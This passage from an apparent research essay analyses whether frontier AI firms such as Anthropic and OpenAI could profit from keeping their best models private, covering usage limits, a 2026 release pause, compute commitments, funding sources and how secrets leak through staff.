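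Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, had a different objection, which Willison (2026) also quotes. Howard argued that if Anthropic wants to slow AI self-improvement, the firm with the best model should agree not to use it for AI research but let everyone else do so. Anthropic instead used its best model to advance the frontier and hindered others who tried to do the same, which also increased its power over them. Howard doesn't want to slow AI research himself, so he was testing Anthropic's consistency rather than recommending this plan.

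Howard is right about the asymmetry, and it matters more for exclusive value than the other limits do. Anthropic sells the otherwise barred hacking and biology skills to vetted organisations, but no customer may use Claude to build a competing model. Contrary to Howard's claim, his alternative wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing, because a rival just behind could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to the rival instead of the first firm, and the two could keep overtaking each other.

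The limit on AI development was also very cheap. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At its third-quarter rate, 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue would be roughly $20 million a year. On the earlier estimates, a firm that gave up all its sales to speed its research would pay about $19 billion for each extra month of lead, or $26 million an hour. The limit would therefore be a cheaper way to extend a lead if it slowed Anthropic's rivals by even one hour a year.

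The limit may not slow rivals by much more than that. Most of the programming in AI research looks like any other programming, and Anthropic said the limit would not affect the vast majority of coding work. Rivals also have strong models of their own. Still, a firm can keep one valuable use to itself at almost no cost, which makes withdrawing the whole model harder to justify.

### Selling only products

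No leading AI firm has tried Kantrowitz's more drastic plan of closing its API and selling only products. A firm that did so would lose a lot of revenue. Anthropic, for example, would lose business from companies like Salesforce, which has made Claude the default model in its customer-management software and in Slack, its workplace messaging service. The plan would also protect a firm's lead less than intended, because rivals can distil finished products too, as MiniMax did with Claude Code.

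Another difficulty with the plan is that a firm can't hurt an app maker much by refusing to supply it while other firms sell good models. OpenAI tried this on a small scale on 12 November 2026, when it cut off Cursor's API access after SpaceX, xAI's owner, bought Cursor. OpenAI cited previous breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies. Tunguz reports that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic gave Cursor more capacity the same day. OpenAI lost the sales, and Cursor's users could carry on with Claude.

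Closing an API makes more sense if the firm's own product is far better than anything a competitor can build with another model. The firm would still be selling access to its model, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

### The pause of November 2026

Amodei disclosed in his essay of 30 November that Anthropic had recently paused general release of new frontier models because it had found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models. The pause has no end date; Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that it will last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". The January date that news reports gave for the pause applies to a separate decision to delay the start of training for the next model.

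Anthropic kept selling everything it already sold, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November, and the cheaper Claude models. It also continued smaller-scale research internally. The pause probably cost Anthropic some of the extra sales that new models bring, but Amodei gave no figure. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

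Outsiders would find it hard to tell a pause like this from hoarding, because in both cases the firm has stopped selling its newest models and is still doing research. The most useful clue is whether the firm also restricts its own use and development of models. Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use during further testing, and had agreed to wait 14 days before using new ones for capabilities research. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work. Those are strange choices for a firm trying to profit from a private model, since they reduce what it can earn from using the model internally.

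They don't remove the advantage entirely. Anthropic didn't say how much its staff could still use the restricted model, and a model that passes its internal tests before the filters are ready could be useful inside the company for months. If the pause lasted half a year and Anthropic reported large savings or new products from unreleased models, that would be the first real evidence for the argument. So far it has reported neither.

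### Results from unreleased models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results from models they had not released. In July 2025 OpenAI published an experimental model's solutions to five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and said it would not sell a model that good at mathematics for many months. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published technical details of some of the software flaws the model had found, after maintainers had fixed them. Anthropic reported that one flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone unnoticed for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

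Neither firm gave up much income by publishing. Solutions to Olympiad problems have no obvious buyer, and a software flaw is worth much less once maintainers have fixed it. The results also advertised the models to customers, investors and recruits.

OpenAI has also advertised future models more directly. In September Altman told Axios (2026) that it had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". A firm planning to profit quietly from a private model would have good reason not to announce it. These cases do show that a firm can use a model before the public can buy it and choose which results to reveal.

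### Altman's statement against hoarding

In July 2026, Altman said he wanted to put AI "in everyone's hands" and called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". He repeated the worry in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). His consistency is some evidence that he means it, as is the fact that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, most of them without paying.

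But the statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a much longer lead. It was easy for Altman to make when OpenAI had several close competitors and depended on its customers for income. It also set no deadline, so he could delay a model for a long time without going back on his word. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said around the same time that AI firms might have to pace development so that society could adjust. OpenAI had also already reserved some versions of its models for vetted users.

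Altman's promise would allow the plan he was rejecting. ChatGPT puts a model in everyone's hands without letting other companies build on it, so OpenAI could close its API and still claim to have kept its word. But it would break the promise if it never sold the model in any form.

No AI firm in these cases has shown a profit from internal use alone. Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to sell and to whom, sometimes under government pressure, but their reported income still came from customers using their models. Anthropic comes closest by banning customers from using its models to build competing ones, which reserves a valuable use for itself. Even so, it earns money from that use mainly by selling access to the next model.

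## Whether the money could be raised without selling access

A firm that stopped selling access would lose its main income at once, but its chips, buildings and staff would cost nearly as much as before. It would have to cover these costs with savings or outside money until its internal projects earned enough to replace the lost income. A firm that had never sold access would need outside money from the start.

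### What staying at the frontier costs

Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it published its prospectus in October 2026, as Mowshowitz notes. It had used so little because its customers had paid most of its bills. It had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion, mostly on computing. By 10 November those commitments had grown to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

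Anthropic may be able to avoid some of its $895.4 billion in commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total carries termination rights or depends on conditions not yet met. But the total excludes contracts without a fixed price, which could add another $150 to 175 billion. Anthropic also owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

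Customers have promised Anthropic far less in return. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, and that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Amodei has said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay if demand disappoints, but even that plan depends on some sales.

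OpenAI has less room to stop selling. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% above its earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, compared with Anthropic's $567 million. OpenAI is selling access at a rate of over $40 billion a year, and without those sales it would use up about $85 billion a year with the same chips and staff.

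OpenAI's plans also depend on more sales. It told investors in February 2026 that it would spend $600 billion on computing, and raised that to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Yet it lowered its forecast of the cash it would use up from 2026 to 2030, to $278 billion. Presumably it expected customers to pay for the extra chips.

### How long the cash would last

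Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including pay in shares and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without such items, its costs were about $14.5 billion, or $58 billion a year. To break even at that size without customers, Anthropic would have to earn $58 billion a year from internal projects. To replace its sales, it would have to earn $68 billion.

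Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, according to Nolan. In November it raised another $91.6 billion by listing its shares and $26 billion from a private sale to business partners, according to Anthropic (2026). The total is about $264 billion before fees.

If a firm has C in cash, spends X a year and earns P a year from internal use, its cash lasts

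C/(X − P)

years. The table sets P to zero. Except in the first row, it assumes that Anthropic signs no new contracts, keeps its costs other than computing at $18.5 billion a year, and spreads its computing payments evenly from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

| Case | Yearly spending | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stays at the third-quarter rate | $58 billion | 4.6 years |
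| Anthropic pays for computing as agreed | $89 billion, then $136 billion | 2.3 years |
| The same, without the money raised in November | $89 billion, then $136 billion | 1.4 years |
| As agreed, but it cancels a quarter of the computing from October 2027 | $89 billion, then $106 billion | 2.6 years |

Given its actual commitments, Anthropic would run out of money in early 2029. The $1 billion a year that Abramovitch thinks an AI firm could make from trading would give it about six more days. To last until the end of 2030, it would have to earn an average of $63 billion a year from internal projects, starting immediately. New drugs couldn't help in time, because they would earn nothing for about eight years. Anthropic could rent some of its chips to other companies while keeping its model private, but that would leave fewer chips for the projects meant to replace its sales.

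These figures overstate the cost for a firm that planned from the start to keep its models private, because it would never have bought chips to serve customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on computing for customers. If so, customers used about a fifth of the capacity, much less than the half to two thirds estimated earlier, and each gigawatt sold earned more than those estimates suggest.

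At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's research computing costs $32 billion a year on Kahn's split, or $13 billion if customers use two thirds of the capacity. A private lab would need roughly $40 billion to $95 billion to match that research for three years, before paying any staff. It would need more if its rivals kept expanding.

### Labs with nothing to sell

Investors have put billions of dollars into labs without products, but not tens of billions. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, three months before it started selling a tool for customising models. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded to develop AI for engineering and manufacturing, started in 2025 with $6.2 billion, some of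 it Bezos's own money. The table compares these sums, and the $7.7 billion that Isomorphic Labs has raised, with what Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026.

| Lab | Raised without a product on the market | Time it would pay for Anthropic's research computing |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | 5 weeks |
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion by the end of 2025 | 8 weeks |
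| Project Prometheus | $6.2 billion | 17 weeks |
| Isomorphic Labs | $7.7 billion | 21 weeks |

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, disputed this kind of comparison in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He argued that larger firms spend much of their money on serving customers, sales staff and research into product features, so the difference in money left for basic research is much smaller than the difference in totals.

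That argument was reasonable at the time. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would have paid for about nine months of Anthropic's research computing at its 2025 rate. But Anthropic has since increased that spending to nearly five times the 2025 rate, using money that Safe Superintelligence doesn't have. A small lab could still get ahead with a better idea, as DeepSeek did for a while with efficient training, but it would then need far more money to apply the idea at scale before others found it too.

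Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, after losing about $1.7 billion on its operations in the first quarter, and $117.6 billion in November, after a third-quarter loss. These rounds count against the argument, made by a writer on the online forum LessWrong, that the leading labs could raise only about one more round while unprofitable.

These were small losses at a company whose revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, so OpenAI is a harder test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) gives unverified figures showing that OpenAI wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At its 2026 rate, it would use up $20 billion in just over five months, so it will need to raise several more rounds while unprofitable or take on a lot of debt. If investors keep funding it, the LessWrong writer is wrong about firms with large sales.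 The claim could still be roughly right for a firm with no sales, because a single round big enough to compete would be more than ten times what Safe Superintelligence has raised.

### What each kind of funder needs to see

Venture investors ask for the least evidence. They expect many of their investments to fail, so a small chance of an enormous return can be enough, and Sutskever's reputation apparently persuaded some of them to invest in his company when it had no product. But almost no venture fund has $50 billion. To raise that much, a lab would have to convince many investors at once, and most of them would probably want to test the model.

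Suppliers of chips and cloud computing have another reason to invest, because the firm spends the money on their products. Amazon agreed in April to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. Amazon paid only $5 billion of its investment upfront and tied the rest to milestones. The November private sale raised money from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and three other chip companies.

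A supplier could in principle back a firm that never sells access, as long as the firm pays for its chips. But the suppliers' investments are small compared with what they expect to get back. The $26 billion from November would cover less than a tenth of what Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so the rest has to come from elsewhere. These three companies would also lose their share of Claude sales if Anthropic stopped selling access.

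Lenders care about regular payments because they get no share of the gains if a borrower succeeds enormously. Forkast describes $71 billion of debt that separate companies take on to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The safest part of the debt relies on Broadcom's credit rating instead of Anthropic's. If lenders wanted another company's backing for Anthropic, which has $68 billion in yearly sales, a firm with no sales would need an even stronger guarantor or a large deposit.

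The same applies to data centres. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The buildings' owners can borrow to build them because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. The less lenders believe that promise, the more interest the owners would have to pay.

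Public shareholders can provide the largest sums, but they want growth. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50%. If the higher margin goes with the lower revenue, gross profit would be about $175 billion a year. Internal use would have to earn nearly as much as the whole trading industry's net revenue to justify the same valuation.

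Stock market investors sometimes fund companies with nothing on sale. Moderna, a drug company, raised about $600 million when it listed in 2018, two years before regulators authorised its first product. But drug companies publish trial results before they have a product to sell, so investors can judge them on something other than revenue. An AI firm could publish test scores in the same way, but its rivals would then learn how far ahead it was.

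A rich parent company is the best funder for a lab that wants to keep its models private. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and paid for years of losses. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. In 2020 DeepMind made its first profit, £44 million, and all its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. Alphabet was both owner and customer, so it could largely decide what profit DeepMind made. The accounts show that a parent can support a lab for years, but they are poor evidence of what the lab's work was worth when used only internally.

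### How investors reacted to new models and delays

Investors in a firm that sells access usually want its newest model on sale. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, some investors told Reuters they were re-evaluating Anthropic's position as the leading supplier of AI tools to businesses. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI that the payments company Ramp tracks, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Three people told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new release in response.

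Other investors were not worried, because large companies are slow to change suppliers and the investors expected the lead to keep passing between firms. Anthropic discussed how to balance new releases against profit. Rising interest rates had made investors care more about when they would be paid. This is a problem for a private model that needs years to make money, because higher rates reduce the value of distant profits. At 5% a year, $100 billion in eight years is worth $68 billion today, and at 8% it is worth $54 billion.

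Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November, after it announced its delay and pause. This was the clearest apparent sign that investors would tolerate waiting, but one day's move proves little, particularly for a share that had been trading for less than two weeks. On its first day, the share opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and closed 17% above it, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). That was a fall of about 13% during the day, nearly twice the size of the later rise.

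Investors had other news to react to on 30 November. Nolan reports that rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, had spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Some investors may have bought shares because they thought its unreleased models were extraordinary, and others because a delay might reduce costs or the risk of regulation. None of these reasons implies that they wanted Anthropic to stop selling its existing models.

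### Meta's spare capacity

Advertising revenue has let Meta spend on the scale of a leading AI firm without selling access. Its AI infrastructure budget for 2026 was close to $145 billion, and most of its capacity has served its own business. In July, Bloomberg reported that Meta was considering renting spare chips to other companies and selling them access to hosted models. *Compute Meta-Morphosis*, by saanyaojha, reports that Meta's shares rose on the news and that shares of companies that rent out chips fell.

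Meta was still planning this and had not announced a product, price or launch date. Renting out bare chips would also keep its models private, whereas hosting models for customers would mean selling access. But the report suggests that even a rich parent company's shareholders like to see outside income from expensive chips. saanyaojha explains that an unused hour on a chip can't be saved and sold later, so once a company has paid for the chips, using them matters more than keeping them exclusive.

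A reader replied that Meta's advertising systems already make good use of most of its chips, and that Meta would rent out only the excess. The reader cited a Wells Fargo estimate that renting out one gigawatt would bring Meta about $20 billion at a margin of 85%. The margin is so high because the estimate treats the chips as already paid for. Both positions fit the earlier rule for dividing capacity. Meta was also one of Anthropic's largest customers in 2026, so money and spare chips had not given it a model good enough to meet all its needs.

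### What founder control changes

Shareholders can put less pressure on a firm if they can't replace the people who run it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual arrangement in which the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single share, which carries no right to profits. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. Many of the business partners that own shares, such as Google and Nvidia, have no ordinary voting rights on the shares they bought in November.

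Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives them a good defence if they hold a model back because it is dangerous, but it would be a weaker defence for keeping a safe and useful model private to make money from trading.

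In principle, Anthropic's leaders could take the $264 billion, stop selling access and spend the next two years trying to make internal use profitable, and outside shareholders couldn't vote to stop them. But the leaders couldn't make anyone provide more money when it ran out. Suppliers would still expect payment on time, and the share price would probably fall as soon as the plan became clear, making it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares.

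Meta's experience shows that voting control gives a founder some freedom from investors, but not complete freedom. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so other shareholders couldn't remove him when Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day in October 2022, after it forecast more heavy spending, partly on virtual reality. Two weeks later Meta announced 11,000 job cuts, but it kept investing in virtual reality for years. Zuckerberg could afford this because the advertising business was still profitable. A pure AI lab that had given up its sales would have no such income.

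OpenAI has also reduced the pressure by staying off the stock market. Altman said on 12 September that the company would not list in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time to do so. OpenAI still has to persuade private investors to cover its losses, and they may be harder to please than shareholders who have no vote.

### Income, private disclosure and public disclosure

Investors may require a firm to earn income, to tell them privately about its model, or to tell the public. A firm that must earn income has to sell access only if it can't earn enough in other ways. Telling investors privately lets the firm keep the model to itself, but more people then know about it. Telling the public ends the secrecy, but the firm may still profit from using the model internally.

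| Funder | Income it needs to see | What the firm has to tell it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investors | None at first | Its plans, and probably some results | Usually the amount raised |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Enough to pay for the chips | How much capacity it needs, and when | Large contracts, if the supplier is listed |
| Lenders | Enough for regular payments, or a guarantor | Its accounts and contracts | Little |
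| Public shareholders | Growing revenue or profit | What it publishes | Accounts, commitments and risks |
| Rich parent | None for years | Anything the parent asks for | Often only the group's totals |

Information that a firm discloses privately can still become public. OpenAI isn't listed, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its 2025 accounts and the Financial Times verified them. They show an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI's July presentation to investors had reached the press by September. A supplier can also reveal a firm's plans. SpaceX disclosed its data-centre deal with Anthropic in its prospectus, months before Anthropic published one.

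US securities law requires listed companies to publish regular accounts and forbids them to mislead investors, but it does not generally require them to describe every model they have built. A listed AI firm could therefore keep a private model's capabilities secret, but it would have to report $60 billion a year in trading profits. Competitors would start looking for the cause as soon as they read the accounts.

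The firm could hide a private model's profits most easily inside a much larger business. Outsiders could hardly have spotted the gain from Meta's better advertising models in its accounts if Meta hadn't told investors about them. A parent company like Meta or Alphabet can pay for a private model without disclosing what the model earns, though such a company also has less need of the best model.

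## What staff and partners know

A rich parent company can hide a private model's profits in its accounts, but the people who train the model and work with it will still know about it. Some of them will eventually talk or take a job elsewhere, and how much that harms the firm depends on what they know.

### Existence, use and method

The least damaging leak is that a strong model exists. Rivals mostly assume that a leading firm has something better in-house, and a rumour gives them neither the model nor a way to build it. It may still lead them to spend more on similar research, and it will attract recruiters, thieves and governments.

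If people learn what the firm uses the model for, the harm depends on the business. A trading method becomes less profitable as others copy it. But a patent protects a molecule even when others know about it, and an accounting business can keep its savings until competitors get an equally good model.

A leak of the training method ends the lead itself. Suppose a firm is six months ahead because it has found a better way to train models. After one month, a researcher takes the method to a rival, which needs two months to apply it. The lead then ends after three months instead of six, in every business at once. Stealing the finished model would be faster, because the thief could skip the training. Nolan reports that Anthropic has tightened its internal security against this.

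| What gets out | What rivals still lack | What happens to the profit |
|---|---|---|
| A strong model exists | The model and a way to build it | Mostly continues |
| What the firm uses it for | An equally good model | Falls quickly in trading, slowly where patents or loyal customers protect it |
| How to build it | Time and chips | Loses its exclusive part once rivals finish training |

### How soon rivals find out

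Ordinary companies keep new technology secret for about a year. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new technology within 12 to 18 months. They generally had details of how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Firms in Mansfield's sample typically kept a method secret for about a year, which is longer than the three to seven months by which leading AI models are usually ahead. If AI firms kept secrets equally well, their rivals would normally catch up through their own research before they learned the method. Leaks are therefore a bigger threat to a lead of several years, which is also the kind that makes internal use most attractive. To protect a three-year lead, a firm would have to keep its method secret about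 three times as long as those firms typically did.

AI secrets may well leak faster than that. Many leading AI firms have offices in the same city and often hire from each other. On the other hand, rivals can't buy a model that is only used internally and take it apart, as they can with an ordinary product.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that firms most often take 3.3 years to cite each other's work in science and 4.8 years in technology. These delays are much longer than Mansfield's, but a rival can use an idea long before it publishes anything that cites it, so Mansfield's figures are the better guide here.

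### The odds that a group keeps a secret

A secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this. If N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of giving it away in any year, he puts the chance of a leak within t years at

1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)).

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed. One was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence. PRISM and Tuskegee each gave a p of about 4 in a million, and the FBI case gave 245 in a million. The table applies both rates to an AI firm.

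| People who know | Yearly chance that each gives it away | Leak within six months | Leak within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 in a million | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 4 in a million | 0.6% | 6% |
| 300 | 245 in a million | 3.5% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 245 in a million | 23% | 93% |

Even at the higher rate, 3,000 people would probably keep a secret for the length of a typical lead, but almost certainly not for five years.

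These percentages are far less precise than they look. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that didn't. That would make his p too high. Hagen also objects that the three cases have little in common, and that Grimes counted whole workforces as insiders, which would make p too low. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff, as Robbins (2017) points out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. If only 300 of them knew, the same calculation gives 409 in a million, which is higher than the FBI figure.

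Grimes chose large groups so that the estimate would favor the conspirators, and he acknowledged that using exposed cases might bias it the other way. Robbins also found a calculus error, which Grimes fixed in *Correction* (2016). The error affects only groups that change in size, so it doesn't change the table. More strangely, the formula never allows more than one expected leak a year, so a million people would still have a 61% chance of keeping a secret for six months.

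All three cases involved wrongdoing, which is the biggest problem with applying this to an AI firm. The people who exposed it acted largely from conscience and had little to gain. An engineer who knows a profitable training method may have no moral reason to reveal it, but plenty of companies would pay for it.

Hagen also borrows a point from the philosopher David Coady that is more encouraging for a secretive firm. Many secrets only have to last until they have served their purpose. A firm that patents a molecule or sells its shares in time can tolerate a leak the following week.

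### What staff gain by talking

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members can gain a lot by defecting and lose little. By this standard, a valuable training method is very hard to keep secret. Suppose an employee owns 0.01% of a lab worth $100 billion, a stake of $10 million. If a leak of the method cuts the lab's value by 10%, the lab loses $10 billion, but the employee loses only $1 million. A rival could pay the employee many times that amount and still get the method cheaply.

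A rival can learn which ideas worked by hiring one of the firm's employees, who will remember them. It doesn't have to ask for documents, which would be illegal. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of $100 million.

Researchers also want credit for their results. Their reputations depend on work that other people can see, so working at a lab that never publishes or sells anything would hurt their careers. Some hint at results early. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees as one of the clues that came before recent mathematical breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic.

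Others leave because they think their employer is doing something dangerous. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, according to Nolan. People like Coxon are unlikely to sell a training method to a rival, since that would speed up the race they object to. They are more likely to tell the public or a regulator that a dangerous model exists.

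Employees can also make money from a secret without telling anyone. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as the release date of a model. A large bet also leaks information, because it moves the odds, which are public. But a bet on a launch reveals little about how the model works, and employees have much less to bet on if a firm never launches its models.

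### Paying people when nothing is on sale

AI firms pay many of their researchers largely in shares, which gives them a reason to protect the firm's secrets. But staff need buyers to turn those shares into cash. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Those investors could look at ChatGPT's users and revenue. If a lab sells nothing, buyers have to value its shares based on what they believe about a model they can't use.

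The lab's staff can judge its lead better than outsiders can, because they use the model every day. They may think their shares are worth far more than outsiders would pay. That belief keeps them loyal for a while, but eventually they want cash for expenses such as mortgages. The lab then has to show potential buyers some evidence of its lead or accept a low price. Investors who buy shares from staff will want to know much the same things as investors who fund the lab directly.

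Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, lost its co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in mid-2025. Sutskever later told Patel that he had refused Meta's offer to buy the company, and that Gross, who gained a lot of cash by leaving, was the only person to go. So a rival with cash can hire away even a co-founder, but the rest of a small team may stay if they believe in the work.

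A lab could avoid the problem by paying cash bonuses out of its profits, as trading firms do. If 3,000 people each expected $1 million a year, the bonuses would cost $3 billion a year, three times what Abramovitch thinks an AI firm could make from trading. For a team of 300, they would cost $300 million.

### Keeping the circle small

A small team is also the best protection against leaks. At Grimes's higher rate, 30 people have about a 4% chance of leaking a secret within five years, compared with 93% for 3,000. The firm can also divide access, so that traders receive forecasts without knowing which model made them and only a few people need to know the whole training method.

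A firm that wants its model to speed up research has to let researchers use it, and they will soon notice how good it is. Researchers also work more slowly if they can't discuss results with other teams. Better models may ease this conflict between secrecy and speed by doing work that would otherwise require more people. The number of people who know could then fall as the secret becomes more valuable.

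OpenAI restricted which staff had access to o1, its first reasoning model, during development. According to the Financial Times, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who also had access. Reuters still reported the project's code name, Strawberry, in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released a preview of o1. The details of the training method stayed secret longer. DeepSeek published a comparable model in January 2025, but by then it had been able to study o1's answers for four months.

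Contracts give a firm only limited protection. Confidentiality terms and trade secret law can stop an employee from taking files, but not from using general skills and experience in a new job. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Britain enforces reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind bound some of its UK staff for up to a year. A year is longer than a typical lead, so most of what a researcher bound for that long knew would be out of date before they could join a rival.

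Harsh terms can also backfire. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. The terms themselves became a scandal, and OpenAI dropped them in 2024.

### Leaks and rumours in 2026

In late March 2026, less than two weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Fortune reported that the company had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable file store. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell the next day. The leak revealed that the model existed and what it was good at, but not how Anthropic had built it, so it probably did the company little harm. It would have done more harm if Anthropic had been planning to bet against those shares.

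Rumours in November about an AI lab's work on encryption were partly wrong. Over the last weekend of the month, Elon Musk wrote that he had heard from a "few people" that an AI lab could break RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). Many people assumed the lab was Anthropic. By Monday, three people had told Reuters that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained the unpublished result, called it very significant but said it had nothing to do with RSA (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*).

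That evening Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on it that has no practical effect on today's systems, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026). Three independent researchers confirmed the attack in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

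The rumours were right that an AI lab had an unpublished result about encryption, but wrong about the part that would have been worth the most money. For a few days, most outsiders couldn't tell a theoretical paper from a working attack on the internet. Such rumours could help a firm with a real lead, because people who have heard several false alarms may ignore a true one. They can also make a firm look further ahead than it is. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% that Monday and held most of the gain the next morning, when everyone knew the attack was theoretical (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*). Some of the rise may have come from the training delay Anthropic announced the same day.

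At Grimes's higher rate, a firm of 3,000 people would have about one leak every two years. Anthropic had at least these two in 2026, but both happened while it was preparing to publish. The first came from a draft announcement, and the second came partly from a group of outside cryptographers who were reviewing the result and had put up a web page for a "forthcoming statement". A firm that never planned to announce its model would need neither a draft announcement nor outside reviewers, so these cases probably overstate how quickly its secrets would get out.

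### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had earlier co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors* with Stix.

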